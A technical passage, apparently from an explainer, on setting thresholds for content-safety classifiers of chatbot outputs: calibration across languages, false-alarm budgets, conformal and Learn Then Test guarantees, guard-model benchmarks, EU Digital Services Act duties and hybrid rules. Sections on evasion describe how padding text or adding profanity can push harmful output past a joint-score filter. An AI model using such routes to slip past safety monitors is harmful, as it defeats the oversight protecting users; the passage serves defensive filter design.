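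Calibration can also differ between categories even when prevalence is the same. All of Hu's benchmarks were about half harmful, but OLMo's expected calibration error was 3.9% on Aegis, which covers many kinds of unsafe conversation, and 44.6% on BeaverTails, which consists of prompts with responses.

The best evidence on languages comes from *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 *decision models*, language models trained to return a probability for each of several options, on matching items in 14 languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower in other languages than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A confidence threshold that left 5% of accepted answers wrong in English left 10% wrong in Tamil. The largest mismatch was in content safety in Swahili, where accuracy was 15 points lower than in English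 and overconfidence was 11.6 points higher.

The choice of translator affects such results. In all 23 comparisons by Du and colleagues, the models did better on a language model's translations than on human translations of the same items. A developer who tests a classifier on machine-translated English is therefore likely to underestimate the problem.

Choosing a temperature for each language from 500 labelled items lowered the ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English temperature overcorrected, leaving the models underconfident by 2.1 points. Part of the problem was how the scores ranked answers, which rescaling cannot fix. In Tamil, the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 85.3%, compared with 89.5% in English. To get back to 95% accuracy in Tamil, the models could accept only 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English.

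*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting thresholds for each language and never on pooled data. This is simple in principle with separate thresholds, because each score needs only a new cutoff. A joint score may also need new weights if its components lose accuracy at different rates. Either way, the system has to identify the language first, which is less reliable for the low-resource languages that most need the adjustment.

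## How should thresholds be chosen, and how much data does that take?

Even when scores are calibrated, the choice of threshold depends on the developer's aim, which is usually to minimise mistakes, weighted by their severity, to keep false alarms under a set limit, or to get the highest F1. These aims can lead to very different thresholds on the same score.

### Cost, budget and F1

Suppose an output has a calibrated probability *q* of being harmful. Passing it costs *q* × (cost of a miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *q*) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

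*q* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091. Choosing a threshold this way requires calibrated probabilities and a judgment of how bad each error is, but no search over possible thresholds.

With separate thresholds, each category's threshold can reflect how bad a miss is. If missing self-harm is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the self-harm threshold should be about 0.02. But separate thresholds can miss harm that is spread across categories. If an output has a 6% probability of being hateful and a 6% probability of being violent, and the two harms rarely coincide, it has nearly a 12% probability of being harmful. With a threshold of 0.091 for the joint score and for each category, a calibrated joint score would flag this output, but the separate thresholds would let it through.

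To keep to a false-alarm budget of 1%, the developer scores a sample of harmless outputs and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach. This requires neither calibration nor harmful examples, and the threshold doesn't change when harm becomes more or less common. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on text classification, gives an example in which the class to be flagged is twice as common as the other. The threshold that minimises total errors then has a false-alarm rate of 25.7%, while the threshold for a 5% budget still has a rate of 5%.

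To maximise F1, the developer tries many thresholds on labelled validation data and keeps the best. If *p* is the share of outputs that are harmful,

F1 = 2 × *p* × recall / (*p* + *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate).

When *p* is small, even a low false-alarm rate makes the last term large compared with the others, so the best threshold must be strict. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that for calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) points out that unlabelled outputs can help locate this threshold. Their probabilities can be used to predict how many flags will be correct.

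The table applies the three aims to the running example, using the sum of the two scores and assuming that 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful.

| Aim | Flag if the probability of harm is at least | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false alarms | 1.3% | 1% | 69% |
| Lowest cost, if a miss costs ten times a false alarm | 9.1% | 0.12% | 42% |
| Highest F1 | 18% | 0.05% | 31% |

A developer who chooses the 1% budget implicitly treats a miss as about 76 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable for some harms, but it is worth working out before choosing a budget.

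A threshold chosen to maximize F1 can perform badly in use if the validation data has the wrong share of harmful outputs. If half the validation set is harmful, the best threshold on the sum catches 93% of harmful outputs and flags 8.7% of harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.92. In traffic where 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, the same threshold has an F1 of 0.02, while the best threshold for that traffic has an F1 of 0.35.

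### Dividing one budget among thirteen thresholds

Once a developer has fitted the weights of a joint score, they have only one threshold left to choose, and they can try 100 values in 100 checks. Thirteen separate thresholds with 100 possible values each have 10²⁶ combinations, which is too many to test.

Tuning each category alone avoids the search but ignores the budget that the categories share. Giving every category an equal part of the budget respects the limit, but it spends as much on a category that hardly ever occurs as on a common one. A better method is to spend the budget in small steps:

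1. Start with thresholds so high that the rule flags nothing.
2. For each category in turn, work out how far its threshold must fall to add a few false alarms, say 0.01% of harmless outputs, and count the harmful outputs that this would newly catch.
3. Lower only the threshold that would catch the most.
4. Repeat until the overall false-alarm rate reaches the budget.

An output counts as new only if no other category already flags it. If the hate threshold already flags nearly everything that hate/threatening would flag, lowering the hate/threatening threshold uses little of the budget and adds little recall. When the procedure ends, a small increase in budget should add roughly the same recall in every category. Otherwise, moving some of the budget to a category where it adds more recall would help.

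Suppose each harmful output in the running example raises only one of the two scores, *s*₁ in 90% of cases and *s*₂ in the other 10%. At a 1% overall false-alarm rate, equal thresholds of 2.57 catch 29% of harmful outputs. Moving the thresholds to about 2.34 for *s*₁ and 3.44 for *s*₂ raises recall to 34%, but recall for the rarer harm drops from 29% to 8%. A developer who considers the rarer harm more serious should weight each catch in step 3 in proportion to how serious missing it would be.

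The procedure can also stop before it reaches the best combination. If a category produces several false alarms before its first correct flag, each small step shows no benefit, so the procedure never gives that category any budget.

A joint score makes the threshold search easier but requires estimating more quantities first. Linear discriminant analysis on thirteen scores uses 13 variances and 78 covariances, 91 entries in all, plus the average of each score in each class. If harmful and harmless outputs have the same covariances, the plentiful harmless outputs can supply most of the information. Otherwise, a rule that uses the difference needs another 91 entries estimated from harmful outputs alone. Logistic regression estimates only 13 weights and a constant, but it also needs harmful examples, whereas thirteen separate thresholds with equal shares of the budget can be set without them.

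### Why matching the budget on a sample is not enough

A threshold that flags exactly 1% of a sample of harmless outputs won't flag exactly 1% of all harmless outputs. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets with the same two bell curves as one score in the running example. For each, they picked the lowest threshold that kept the sample's false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds also kept the true rate at or below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

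*Neyman-Pearson classification* minimises one kind of error while keeping the other below a limit, here a false-alarm rate of α. Tong and colleagues add a margin so that the true false-alarm rate stays within the limit with high probability. The developer sets aside *n* harmless outputs that were not used to train the score, and picks a threshold that flags *m* of them.

How large can *m* be? Call the score that exactly a share α of all harmless outputs exceed the true cutoff. The chosen threshold breaks the limit only if it lies below the true cutoff, which requires that at most *m* of the *n* scores exceed the true cutoff. Each score does so with probability α, so the chance of breaking the limit is at most

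the sum over *j* from 0 to *m* of C(*n*, *j*) × α*ʲ* × (1 − α)*ⁿ⁻ʲ*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* outputs from *n*. The developer takes the largest *m* for which this sum is no more than δ, the accepted risk of breaking the limit. The result holds for any score, whatever its distribution.

The strictest choice is *m* = 0, where the sum is (1 − α)*ⁿ*. If even that exceeds δ, no threshold will do. Solving (1 − α)*ⁿ* ≤ δ gives the minimum sample,

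*n* = log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% then takes at least 59 harmless outputs, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995, even if the rule flags none of them. (Tong and colleagues print two of their other examples the wrong way round. At 90% confidence, a 5% limit takes 45 outputs, and at 95% confidence, a 10% limit takes 29.)

Using a minimum sample lowers recall considerably, because the threshold must be set at the highest harmless score in the sample. The next table shows how much recall is lost when using the sum of the two scores, with a 1% limit and 95% confidence.

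| Harmless outputs | Flags allowed among them | Average true false-alarm rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 1% of them | 1% | 69% |

With 299 outputs, the safety margin lowers recall by 14 points, which is more than the difference between the sum and the AND rule. A developer with little harmless data may gain more from collecting more of it than from improving how the scores combine.

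*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes how to avoid the minimum sample size by assuming a particular distribution for the scores and calculating the threshold from it. This works with smaller samples, but a 1% threshold then depends on the assumed shape of the far tail.

### A guarantee on average or with high confidence

*Conformal* methods need less data because they give a weaker guarantee. In their basic form, they guarantee only that the false-alarm rate will be within the limit on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. This requires (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) to be at most α, where *m* of the *n* harmless outputs are flagged and α is the limit, so 99 harmless outputs are enough for a 1% limit if none are flagged. But the true rate then still has about a 37% chance of being above 1%.

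*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends the high-confidence version when a single violation has serious consequences and there is enough data. That version also seems sensible for a busy moderation system, which will probably keep one threshold for months. A threshold chosen from an unrepresentative sample would affect every output in that time.

Even the weaker guarantee can clearly improve on ordinary tuning. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tests language-model classifiers with a 1% false-alarm target. Methods without a guarantee missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and thresholds for Claude overshot it by as much as 3 points, producing up to four times as many false alarms as intended. Conformal calibration stayed within the target.

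### Testing several thresholds together

*Learn Then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extends these guarantees to rules with any number of thresholds. The developer starts with a fixed list of candidate settings, each of which could be a complete set of thirteen thresholds. For each setting, the developer counts false alarms on held-out harmless outputs and computes a p-value, here the probability of seeing that few or fewer if the true false-alarm rate were exactly at the limit. The developer certifies the setting if the p-value is small.

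Testing more settings makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of settings. The minimum sample then grows slowly. For a 1% limit and 95% confidence, it rises from 299 for one setting to 757 for a hundred and 1,673 for a million. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this correction in its version of Learn Then Test, with a list of thresholds chosen independently of the test data.

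*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing δ. The developer orders the settings from the safest to the most permissive, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. This works well when neighbouring settings give similar results, as neighbouring thresholds do. The order must not depend on the data used for the tests.

The step-by-step procedure for dividing the budget produces such an order. Each step lowers one threshold slightly, so the steps form a path of settings with a steadily rising false-alarm rate. A developer can work out the path on one dataset and then test the settings along it on another. For a 1% limit, the test needs at least 299 harmless outputs, the same minimum as for a joint score. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a similar data split to learn an order for rules with three thresholds. The joint score therefore has no particular advantage in certification, although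 a poorly chosen path can still miss the best setting.

The method can also enforce several limits at once, for example one on false alarms and another on the miss rate for self-harm. A setting passes only if its largest p-value is small enough. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues chose two thresholds together, one for rejecting unfamiliar images and one for setting how many possible labels to return for the rest. With 8,000 calibration images and δ set to 10%, at least one of the two error rates exceeded its limit in about 10% of trials, as intended.

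### Using the same data twice

Any certified setting is safe to use, so the developer can pick the one with the highest recall, even if the recall estimates come from the same data. This holds only for settings on the original list, not for weights fitted on the test data or thresholds added after looking at the results.

Suppose a developer tries twenty unrelated rules on the same 299 harmless outputs and keeps one that flags nothing. If every rule has a true false-alarm rate just over 1%, each has about a 5% chance of flagging nothing, but the chance that at least one does is about 64%, so the result no longer supports 95% confidence that the chosen rule's rate is at most 1%. Trying twenty thresholds on one score would weaken that confidence less, because their results overlap, but trying twenty versions of a joint score could weaken it almost as much as trying unrelated rules.

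The straightforward solution is to fit weights on one dataset, choose and certify the threshold on a second, and check recall on a third. When data is scarce, cross-validation can rotate the same examples through these roles. For *Video-SafetyBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,132 responses from models that answer questions about videos. They chose a harm-score threshold on four-fifths of the responses and checked it on the rest, five times in all. Judgments made with the threshold agreed with the human labels 91% of the time. This kind of check gives a fair estimate of performance, but the simulation by Tong and colleagues showed that it doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate stays within a limit.

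Harmful outputs mislabeled as harmless can also push the threshold up when they are in the harmless sample, because their scores are high. The rule then catches fewer harmful outputs than it could. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold.

Since most traffic is harmless, a developer might skip the labelling and treat a random sample of traffic as the harmless sample. In 10,000 outputs, about 10 would be harmful. With a 1% limit on false positives, the rule can flag up to 83 outputs, so a few correct flags make little difference. With a 0.1% limit, it can flag only 4, and the harmful outputs alone could reach that number. The developer can fix this by having people label only the few outputs that the rule flags.

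### Ready-made thresholds and tuned ones

The guard model FlexGuard comes with suggested thresholds (Ding, Li and colleagues, February 2026). It was trained to give each text a severity score from 0 to 100, and a written rubric divides that scale into five 20-point bands, from benign to extreme. A strict policy flags everything above benign (threshold 20), a moderate policy also allows low severity (threshold 40), and a loose policy allows moderate severity too (threshold 60).

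The alternative is to choose the threshold with the highest F1 on a validation set. Ding and colleagues reserved 400 examples for this set. The table gives F1 on 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses.

| Policy | Prompts, rubric | Prompts, tuned | Responses, rubric | Responses, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80.6% | 84.0% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Moderate | 83.6% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Loose | 76.6% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 82.4% |
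| Average | 80.3% | 81.8% | 78.7% | 80.3% |

Tuning raised the average by about 1.5 points and slightly lowered F1 under the moderate policy. The rubric thresholds are therefore a decent starting point for a developer with no labelled data.

The way Ding and colleagues prepared the training scores may explain the pattern. They rescaled the scores of texts labelled safe to between 0 and 40, and those of unsafe texts to between 40 and 100, so 40 is a natural threshold that would be hard to improve on. But an unsafe text that the rubric scored 50, in the moderate band, became a 70, above the loose threshold of 60. A higher threshold would suit the loose policy better, and tuning helped most with responses under that policy.

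The results also suggest that tuning thresholds for F1 can lead a guard to flag everything. Under the strict policy, half of the test set counts as unsafe, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.67%. After Ding and colleagues tuned the thresholds, Llama Guard 3 had exactly that F1 for both prompts and responses, and WildGuard had it for responses. Under the moderate policy, 37.5% of the texts count as unsafe, so flagging everything gives 54.55%, which is again exactly WildGuard's F1 for responses. Lipton and colleagues proved that flagging everything is the best strategy for F1 when a classifier's scores carry no information.

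A guard model's F1 can fall under a looser policy just because fewer texts count as unsafe. Ding and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the models are brittle. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts drops from 83.0% under the strict policy to 67.1% under the loose one, but the share of texts that count as unsafe also drops, from 50% to 25%. That change in share alone would lower F1 from 85% to 74% for a classifier with 85% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate under both policies. Reporting recall at a fixed false-alarm rate would separate this effect from brittleness.

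### A budget for harm that gets through

A developer may care less about false alarms than about the share of passed outputs that are harmful, called the *false omission rate*. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, October 2026) sets a limit on this rate. The study covers 47 combinations of model and dataset, and its tasks include moderation, other safety checks and document search. Most of the models return a probability for each decision.

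One study compared three ways to choose a threshold, for budgets from 5% to 50%. The naive method assumes the scores are accurate probabilities and uses the budget as the threshold, so a 15% budget passes everything that scores below 0.15. The empirical method picks a threshold that meets the budget on calibration data. The third method is Learn Then Test with 90% confidence.

| Method | Produced a usable threshold, of 282 cases | Exceeded the budget on test data | Average excess |
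|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

The empirical method exceeded the budget in about half of the cases, much as in the simulation by Tong and colleagues, but usually only slightly. The naive method exceeded it slightly less often but sometimes by far more. With a 15% budget, 60.9% of the prompts that one model passed on the Aegis moderation dataset were harmful. The naive method could also be stricter than necessary. On WildGuardMix, a model called Jev passed 68.7% of benign prompts with the naive threshold and 96.8% with the certified one, while staying within the same budget.

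Learn Then Test often certified no threshold, in which case the system has to block everything. With a 5% budget, it certified only 10 of 47 thresholds. The 7.8% therefore covers fewer and probably easier cases than the other two percentages, so the gap between the methods somewhat overstates Learn Then Test's advantage. Random variation in the test sets accounts for some of the cases over budget.

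Sample size is part of the difficulty. The same minimum applies, but *n* now counts only the examples that the rule passes. If none of them are harmful, 90% confidence requires at least 45 such examples for a 5% budget and at least 22 for a 10% budget.

These budgets make sense for test sets where around half of the examples are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, passing everything already gives a false omission rate of 0.1%. To show with 90% confidence that a rule cuts this rate to 0.05%, people would have to read at least 4,605 passed outputs and find no harmful ones, whereas checking a false-alarm rate requires reading only the outputs that the rule flags.

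### Rare categories and updated models

Limits on the miss rate follow the same formula, except that *n* counts harmful outputs. Showing with 95% confidence that a rule misses at most 10% of self-harm content requires at least 29 examples, which is enough only if the rule catches all of them. If self-harm occurs in 0.04% of outputs, the share that Markov and colleagues found in prompts, a random sample would need about 72,500 outputs to contain that many examples. For hateful threats, which occurred in 0.017% of prompts, it would need about 171,000 if the share in outputs were the same.

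Tong and colleagues faced the same problem in data on state-led mass killings, which began in only 60 of 6,365 observations. For their best method, they suggest limiting missed cases to 20%, with 90% confidence, if up to 40% false alarms are acceptable.

Developers can find harmful examples faster by searching among high-scoring outputs, but recall measured on those examples will be too high because the search skips the harmful outputs that score low, which are the ones a threshold misses. When a narrow category has only a few examples, it seems safer to give it a fixed share of the false-alarm budget, based on how serious the harm is, than to set its share using the step-by-step procedure, which would be relying on two or three catches.

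All of these guarantees depend on the assumption that future outputs resemble the sample. A new version of the classifier breaks that assumption, and a new version of the chatbot or a new kind of attack can break it too. Messoudi and Mansar note that controlling risk would then require periodic recalibration or some other adjustment.

After a classifier update, a developer with separate thresholds can run the stored harmless outputs through the new version and use the scores to set new thresholds, with no new labels. Refitting a joint score's weights also requires harmful examples. If the chatbot has changed too, the old outputs may no longer be representative, and the developer needs a fresh sample. A developer who certifies thresholds every month at 95% confidence could have as much as a 46% chance of approving at least one threshold over the limit in twelve independent checks.

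## When are separate thresholds still the better choice?

Separate thresholds are easy to reset after an update because resetting them requires only harmless outputs. They also fit some policies and laws better and limit false alarms when scores start to move together. A well-designed joint score can match some of these advantages, but not all at once.

### Categories that need their own limit

Sexual content involving minors is unacceptable however innocent a text looks in every other category, but a plain sum can miss it when the other scores are low. With thirteen independent scores on the running example's scale, the threshold for the sum must be about 8.4 to keep false alarms at 1%. A text that scores 6 for sexual content involving minors and 0 for everything else would not be flagged. If each category instead has its own threshold, and the 1% is divided equally among them, a score of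 3.17 in that category is enough to flag the text.

Other joint scores avoid this problem. A developer can multiply each category's probability by how bad missing that harm is relative to a false alarm, add up the results and flag the output when the total exceeds 1. If missing sexual content involving minors is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a probability of about 0.1% triggers a flag by itself. But this method requires accurate probabilities near 0.1% in a category with very few examples, while a fixed limit requires only a score that ranks texts well and a sample of harmless texts.

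Neither separate thresholds nor a joint score can catch a harm the classifier doesn't check for. OpenAI's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, and the model returns a score of 0 in that category for an image sent without text. A developer who handles images needs another detector for this content.

Some harms also come with their own legal duties. The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text from the Council of the EU, covers hosting providers, meaning services that store what users supply. They must promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A joint score doesn't single out those cases, so a hosting provider would still need the threat score. (The article doesn't say whether a high score alone makes a provider "aware".)

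### Naming the broken rule

People whose posts are removed will want to know which rule they broke. They can learn at least the broad category from a hate flag, but not from a joint score of 3.4. Article 17 of the same act requires a hosting provider to send a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes the user's content, stops payments, or suspends the user's account or the service. The statement must name the law or contract term at issue, explain why the content violates it, and, where applicable, disclose the use of automated tools.

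The duty applies to hosting providers of every size, because the act's exemptions for small companies don't extend to Article 17. It doesn't apply if the provider lacks the user's contact details, if the content is deceptive bulk advertising, or if an authority ordered the restriction.

Article 17 also applies only when a provider restricts information "provided by the recipient of the service" because it is illegal or against the terms. A chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own model, so withholding it doesn't seem to require a statement of reasons. If a user posts the same answer on Reddit and Reddit removes it on those grounds, Reddit must provide one. The European Commission has designated Reddit as a very large online platform, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

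A company that suspends an account because of what the user typed might also have to give the user reasons, but only if its chatbot counts as a hosting service. That is unclear even for ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and that the resulting duties start in January 2027. They consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

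Article 15 applies more widely, to all providers of intermediary services except small ones, which are exempt unless they are very large platforms. Providers' yearly reports must break down their own moderation by type of violation and give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools. Separate thresholds directly produce the counts for each type of violation.

A system can still use a joint score to decide what to flag, then report whichever category contributed most to it. This works when one category dominates, but the sum rule also flags an output at (2.4, 2.4), where neither score reaches its separate threshold of 2.57. That output is probably harmful in some way, but the scores don't show which rule it broke, so a person has to read it.

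### When a higher score makes a flag less likely

A fitted joint score can give a category a negative weight, as the profanity example showed. If that category is violence, adding violence to a text could get it past the filter, and a company would struggle to defend that policy.

A *monotonicity constraint*, as defined in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020), prevents a model's output from falling when one input rises and the others stay fixed. In a weighted sum, this means that no weight can be negative. Separate thresholds under an OR rule satisfy the constraint automatically, because raising a score can never remove a flag.

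The table shows how much recall the constraint costs in the running example at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Average scores of harmful outputs | Within-class correlation | Best weights | No negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.9 | 65% | 37% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.5 | 49% | 37% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.9 | 99% | 37% |

In the last three rows, the best allowed weight for the second score is zero, which leaves the recall of the first score alone. The cost can't be any higher. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, proves that a monotonicity constraint never costs more than dropping the constrained inputs would. A model that ignores an input satisfies the constraint, because changing that input never changes its output. The best constrained model must therefore be at least as good as the best model without the input. (With limited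 data, a fitted model can still fall slightly short.)

The constraint may lower accuracy only slightly in practice. Wang and Gupta trained models on 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam. A neural network sometimes gave a student a lower score for having better grades. They attribute such reversals partly to chance patterns where data is sparse, and removing reversals that arise by chance should not reduce accuracy. A simpler model reached a test accuracy of 94.97% with constraints and 94.89% without them, and accuracy also changed little in their other two experiments. The constraint lowers accuracy more when the negative weight corrects for a real and stable correlation.

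A developer can often keep the useful negative weights by constraining only the weights on harm categories. Profanity and text length are not harms in themselves, so a policy may allow them to count against a flag. This would preserve the 99% recall in the last row, but it would also let people try to evade the classifier by adding profanity or padding their text.

### When scores start to move together

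Suppose some harmless users write insults in one text and fight scenes in another. Then new users arrive who put both in the same text, but insults and fight scenes each remain as common overall as before. The correlation between the two scores rises, but each score's distribution stays the same, so a developer who monitors the scores one at a time sees nothing unusual. A new language or a model update could have a similar effect.

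In the next table, a developer sets the thresholds when the two scores are uncorrelated and doesn't change them afterward. Harm raises both scores by 2, and the correlation rises equally in both classes.

| Within-class correlation | Sum: false alarms | Sum: recall | OR rule: false alarms | OR rule: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 69% | 1.0% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 66% | 0.95% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 4.6% | 64% | 0.75% | 34% |

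The sum's false-alarm rate nearly triples at a correlation of 0.5. The OR rule's rate can't exceed the total of the two separate rates, about 1%, whatever the correlation. The difference grows with more categories. For a sum of thirteen scores, a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5.8%, while the rate for thirteen separate thresholds stays within about 1%.

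This favours separate thresholds if false alarms are the main concern, but the OR rule loses more recall, and that loss is harder to notice than the sum's extra false alarms. Almost all traffic is harmless, so when the sum's false alarms jump, its total flags jump too, from about 1.1% of outputs to 2.9%. The OR rule's total barely changes while it misses more harmful outputs. A developer who uses a joint score should therefore monitor how often it flags outputs, and one who uses separate thresholds needs fresh labelled examples to find out what they miss.

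### Does a joint score make evasion harder?

Supporters of joint scores can argue that an evader has to lower several signals at once. This holds for a text that scores high in two categories. For a text at (4, 4), an evader must lower each score by more than 1.43 to pass the OR rule, but must lower the total by more than 4.71 to pass the sum rule, or about 2.36 per score if the reduction is split evenly.

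The argument fails when only one score is high. A text at (4, 0) gets past the OR rule only if the first score falls by more than 1.43, but it gets past the sum if either score falls by more than 0.71. The evader could therefore leave the harmful part alone and lower the second score, which has nothing to do with the harm. If the second score has a negative weight, the evader can get past the rule by raising it. Under the rule from the profanity example, *s*₁ − 0.9 × *s*₂ with a threshold of 1.01, a threat at (3, 0) passes once its profanity score rises above about 2.2.

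Evidence from content safety doesn't settle whether a joint score is better than separate thresholds. R2-Guard detected far more attack prompts than the highest category score did, but Kang and Li (2025) didn't compare the two at the same false-alarm rate. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier (2026) held up well in testing, but too few attacks succeeded to show that it was harder to evade than the earlier designs.

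Research on malware offers clearer evidence about negative weights. *More Is Never Less* (2026) examines attacks that only add material to a malicious program. One such attack evaded a detector called TIF in all 128 cases. It added innocent-looking evidence without hiding the malicious evidence. The share of active internal channels pointing towards malware rose from 46% to 48%, while the share pointing towards harmless software rose from 38% to 51%.

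A monotone detector blocks this route. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that a monotone classifier is guaranteed to resist an attacker who can only increase the features it uses. People who rewrite a text, however, can lower scores as well as raise them. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone models did better against insertions, but models trained to resist both insertions and deletions did better against unrestricted attacks. Making a joint score monotone therefore removes one weakness but doesn't make the classifier hard to evade in general, and the same is true of using an OR rule.

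### From prompts to responses

A joint rule fitted to user prompts may not suit a chatbot's responses. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, studied 1,250 prompts and the responses GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 gave with content filtering turned off. Annotators rated each prompt and each response separately in four categories, on a severity scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high). An item counts as harmful if any category is rated 1 or higher, which is an OR rule applied to human ratings.

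By this standard, 854 prompts but only 141 responses were harmful. The response's highest severity was lower than the prompt's in 61% of pairs, the same in 36% and higher in 3%. The results differed considerably by category.

| Category | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses | Harmful prompts that drew a response harmful in the same category | Harmful responses whose prompt was safe in that category |
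|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 329 | 37 | 7.3% | 35.1% |
| Violence | 230 | 33 | 8.3% | 42.4% |
| Sexual | 189 | 58 | 24.9% | 19.0% |
| Self-harm | 106 | 18 | 11.3% | 33.3% |

Hate was the most common harm in prompts, but sexual content was the most common in responses. Harmful responses were also milder, with about two-thirds at the lowest harmful level, compared with 28% of harmful prompts. The best weights depend on how much harm raises each score, so weights fitted to severe prompts may be wrong for mild responses.

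At most five of the 141 harmful responses (about 3.5%) were harmful in more than one category. This is far below the running example's break-even point of about 34%, so it favours separate thresholds for these four categories, although a text can raise a category's score without being labelled harmful in that category.

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the same texts from a written rubric. Across individual category decisions, its recall fell from 91.7% on prompts to 47.9% on responses, and its precision fell from 82.0% to 23.1%. Harmful responses are rare, which explains part of the drop in precision but not the drop in recall. Even with the recall and false-alarm rate it had on prompts, GPT-5 would have had a precision of only about 40% on responses.

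Its false-alarm rate for self-harm also rose from 0.4% on prompts to 3.5% on responses, while its rate for violence fell from 11.5% to 9.7%. Many errors on responses came from refusals, crisis support and educational explanations that used alarming words. A joint rule fitted to the prompts would probably give the self-harm score too much weight on responses.

Separate thresholds set on prompts would also be wrong for responses, though they would be easier to reset. Category flags don't necessarily give a good explanation either. GPT-5 raised 303 category flags on responses, and 233 of them were wrong. A company that copied those flags into its statements of reasons would often cite a rule that the response had not broken.

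Checking only the responses to harmful prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because it would skip 32 harmful responses, 29 of them at the lowest harmful level.

The annotators wrote short English prompts to cover every category and severity, so the mix doesn't represent ordinary traffic. Hu and colleagues say their results don't validate any particular moderation design. In a second test, with 600 public prompts and six models, sexual content again persisted most often, at 27.1%. But GPT-5 labeled the data for that test, and it performed poorly on responses, so the result is less convincing.

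### A hybrid rule

A developer can combine the two approaches by setting fixed limits for a few categories and using a joint score for the rest. The system flags an output if it reaches any fixed limit or if the joint score reaches its threshold. This is an OR rule with fewer parts than separate thresholds for every category, and its total false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the parts' rates.

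Suppose a third score detects sexual content involving minors. This harm raises only the third score, by 2, while other harms raise *s*₁ and *s*₂ by 2 each. All three scores are uncorrelated within each class. The table divides a 1% false-alarm budget between a fixed limit on the third score and a threshold on the sum of the other two.

| Budget for the fixed limit | Budget for the joint score | Sexual content involving minors caught by the fixed limit | Other harm caught by the joint score |
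|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 14% | 68% |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 19% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 28% | 60% |

Giving 0.2% to the fixed limit lowers the joint score's recall by only about three percentage points. Raising that share to 0.5% lowers it by six more and raises recall for the protected category by nine points, to 28%, which may be worthwhile for such a serious harm. But 28% is still poor, so improving the detector matters more than adjusting the split. If the harm raised the third score by 4 instead of 2, a 0.2% share would be enough to catch 87% of cases.

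If the rule's two parts often raise false alarms on the same outputs, a test of the whole rule on fresh harmless outputs will show a false-alarm rate below the allowed limit, leaving room to flag more outputs.

People can review the outputs near the joint threshold, which is 3.41 with the 0.2% and 0.8% split. The system could withhold outputs with a sum of at least 4.37, which only 0.1% of harmless outputs reach, and send those between 3.41 and 4.37 to a reviewer. In 100,000 outputs with 100 harmful ones, all of the kind that raises both *s*₁ and *s*₂, the reviewer would read about 726, 27 of them harmful. The reviewer could also name the broken rule, which is hardest to do automatically in these borderline cases. In a live chat, there isn't time for a person to review an output before it is shown, so the application would have to withhold these outputs at first, or show them and check afterwards.

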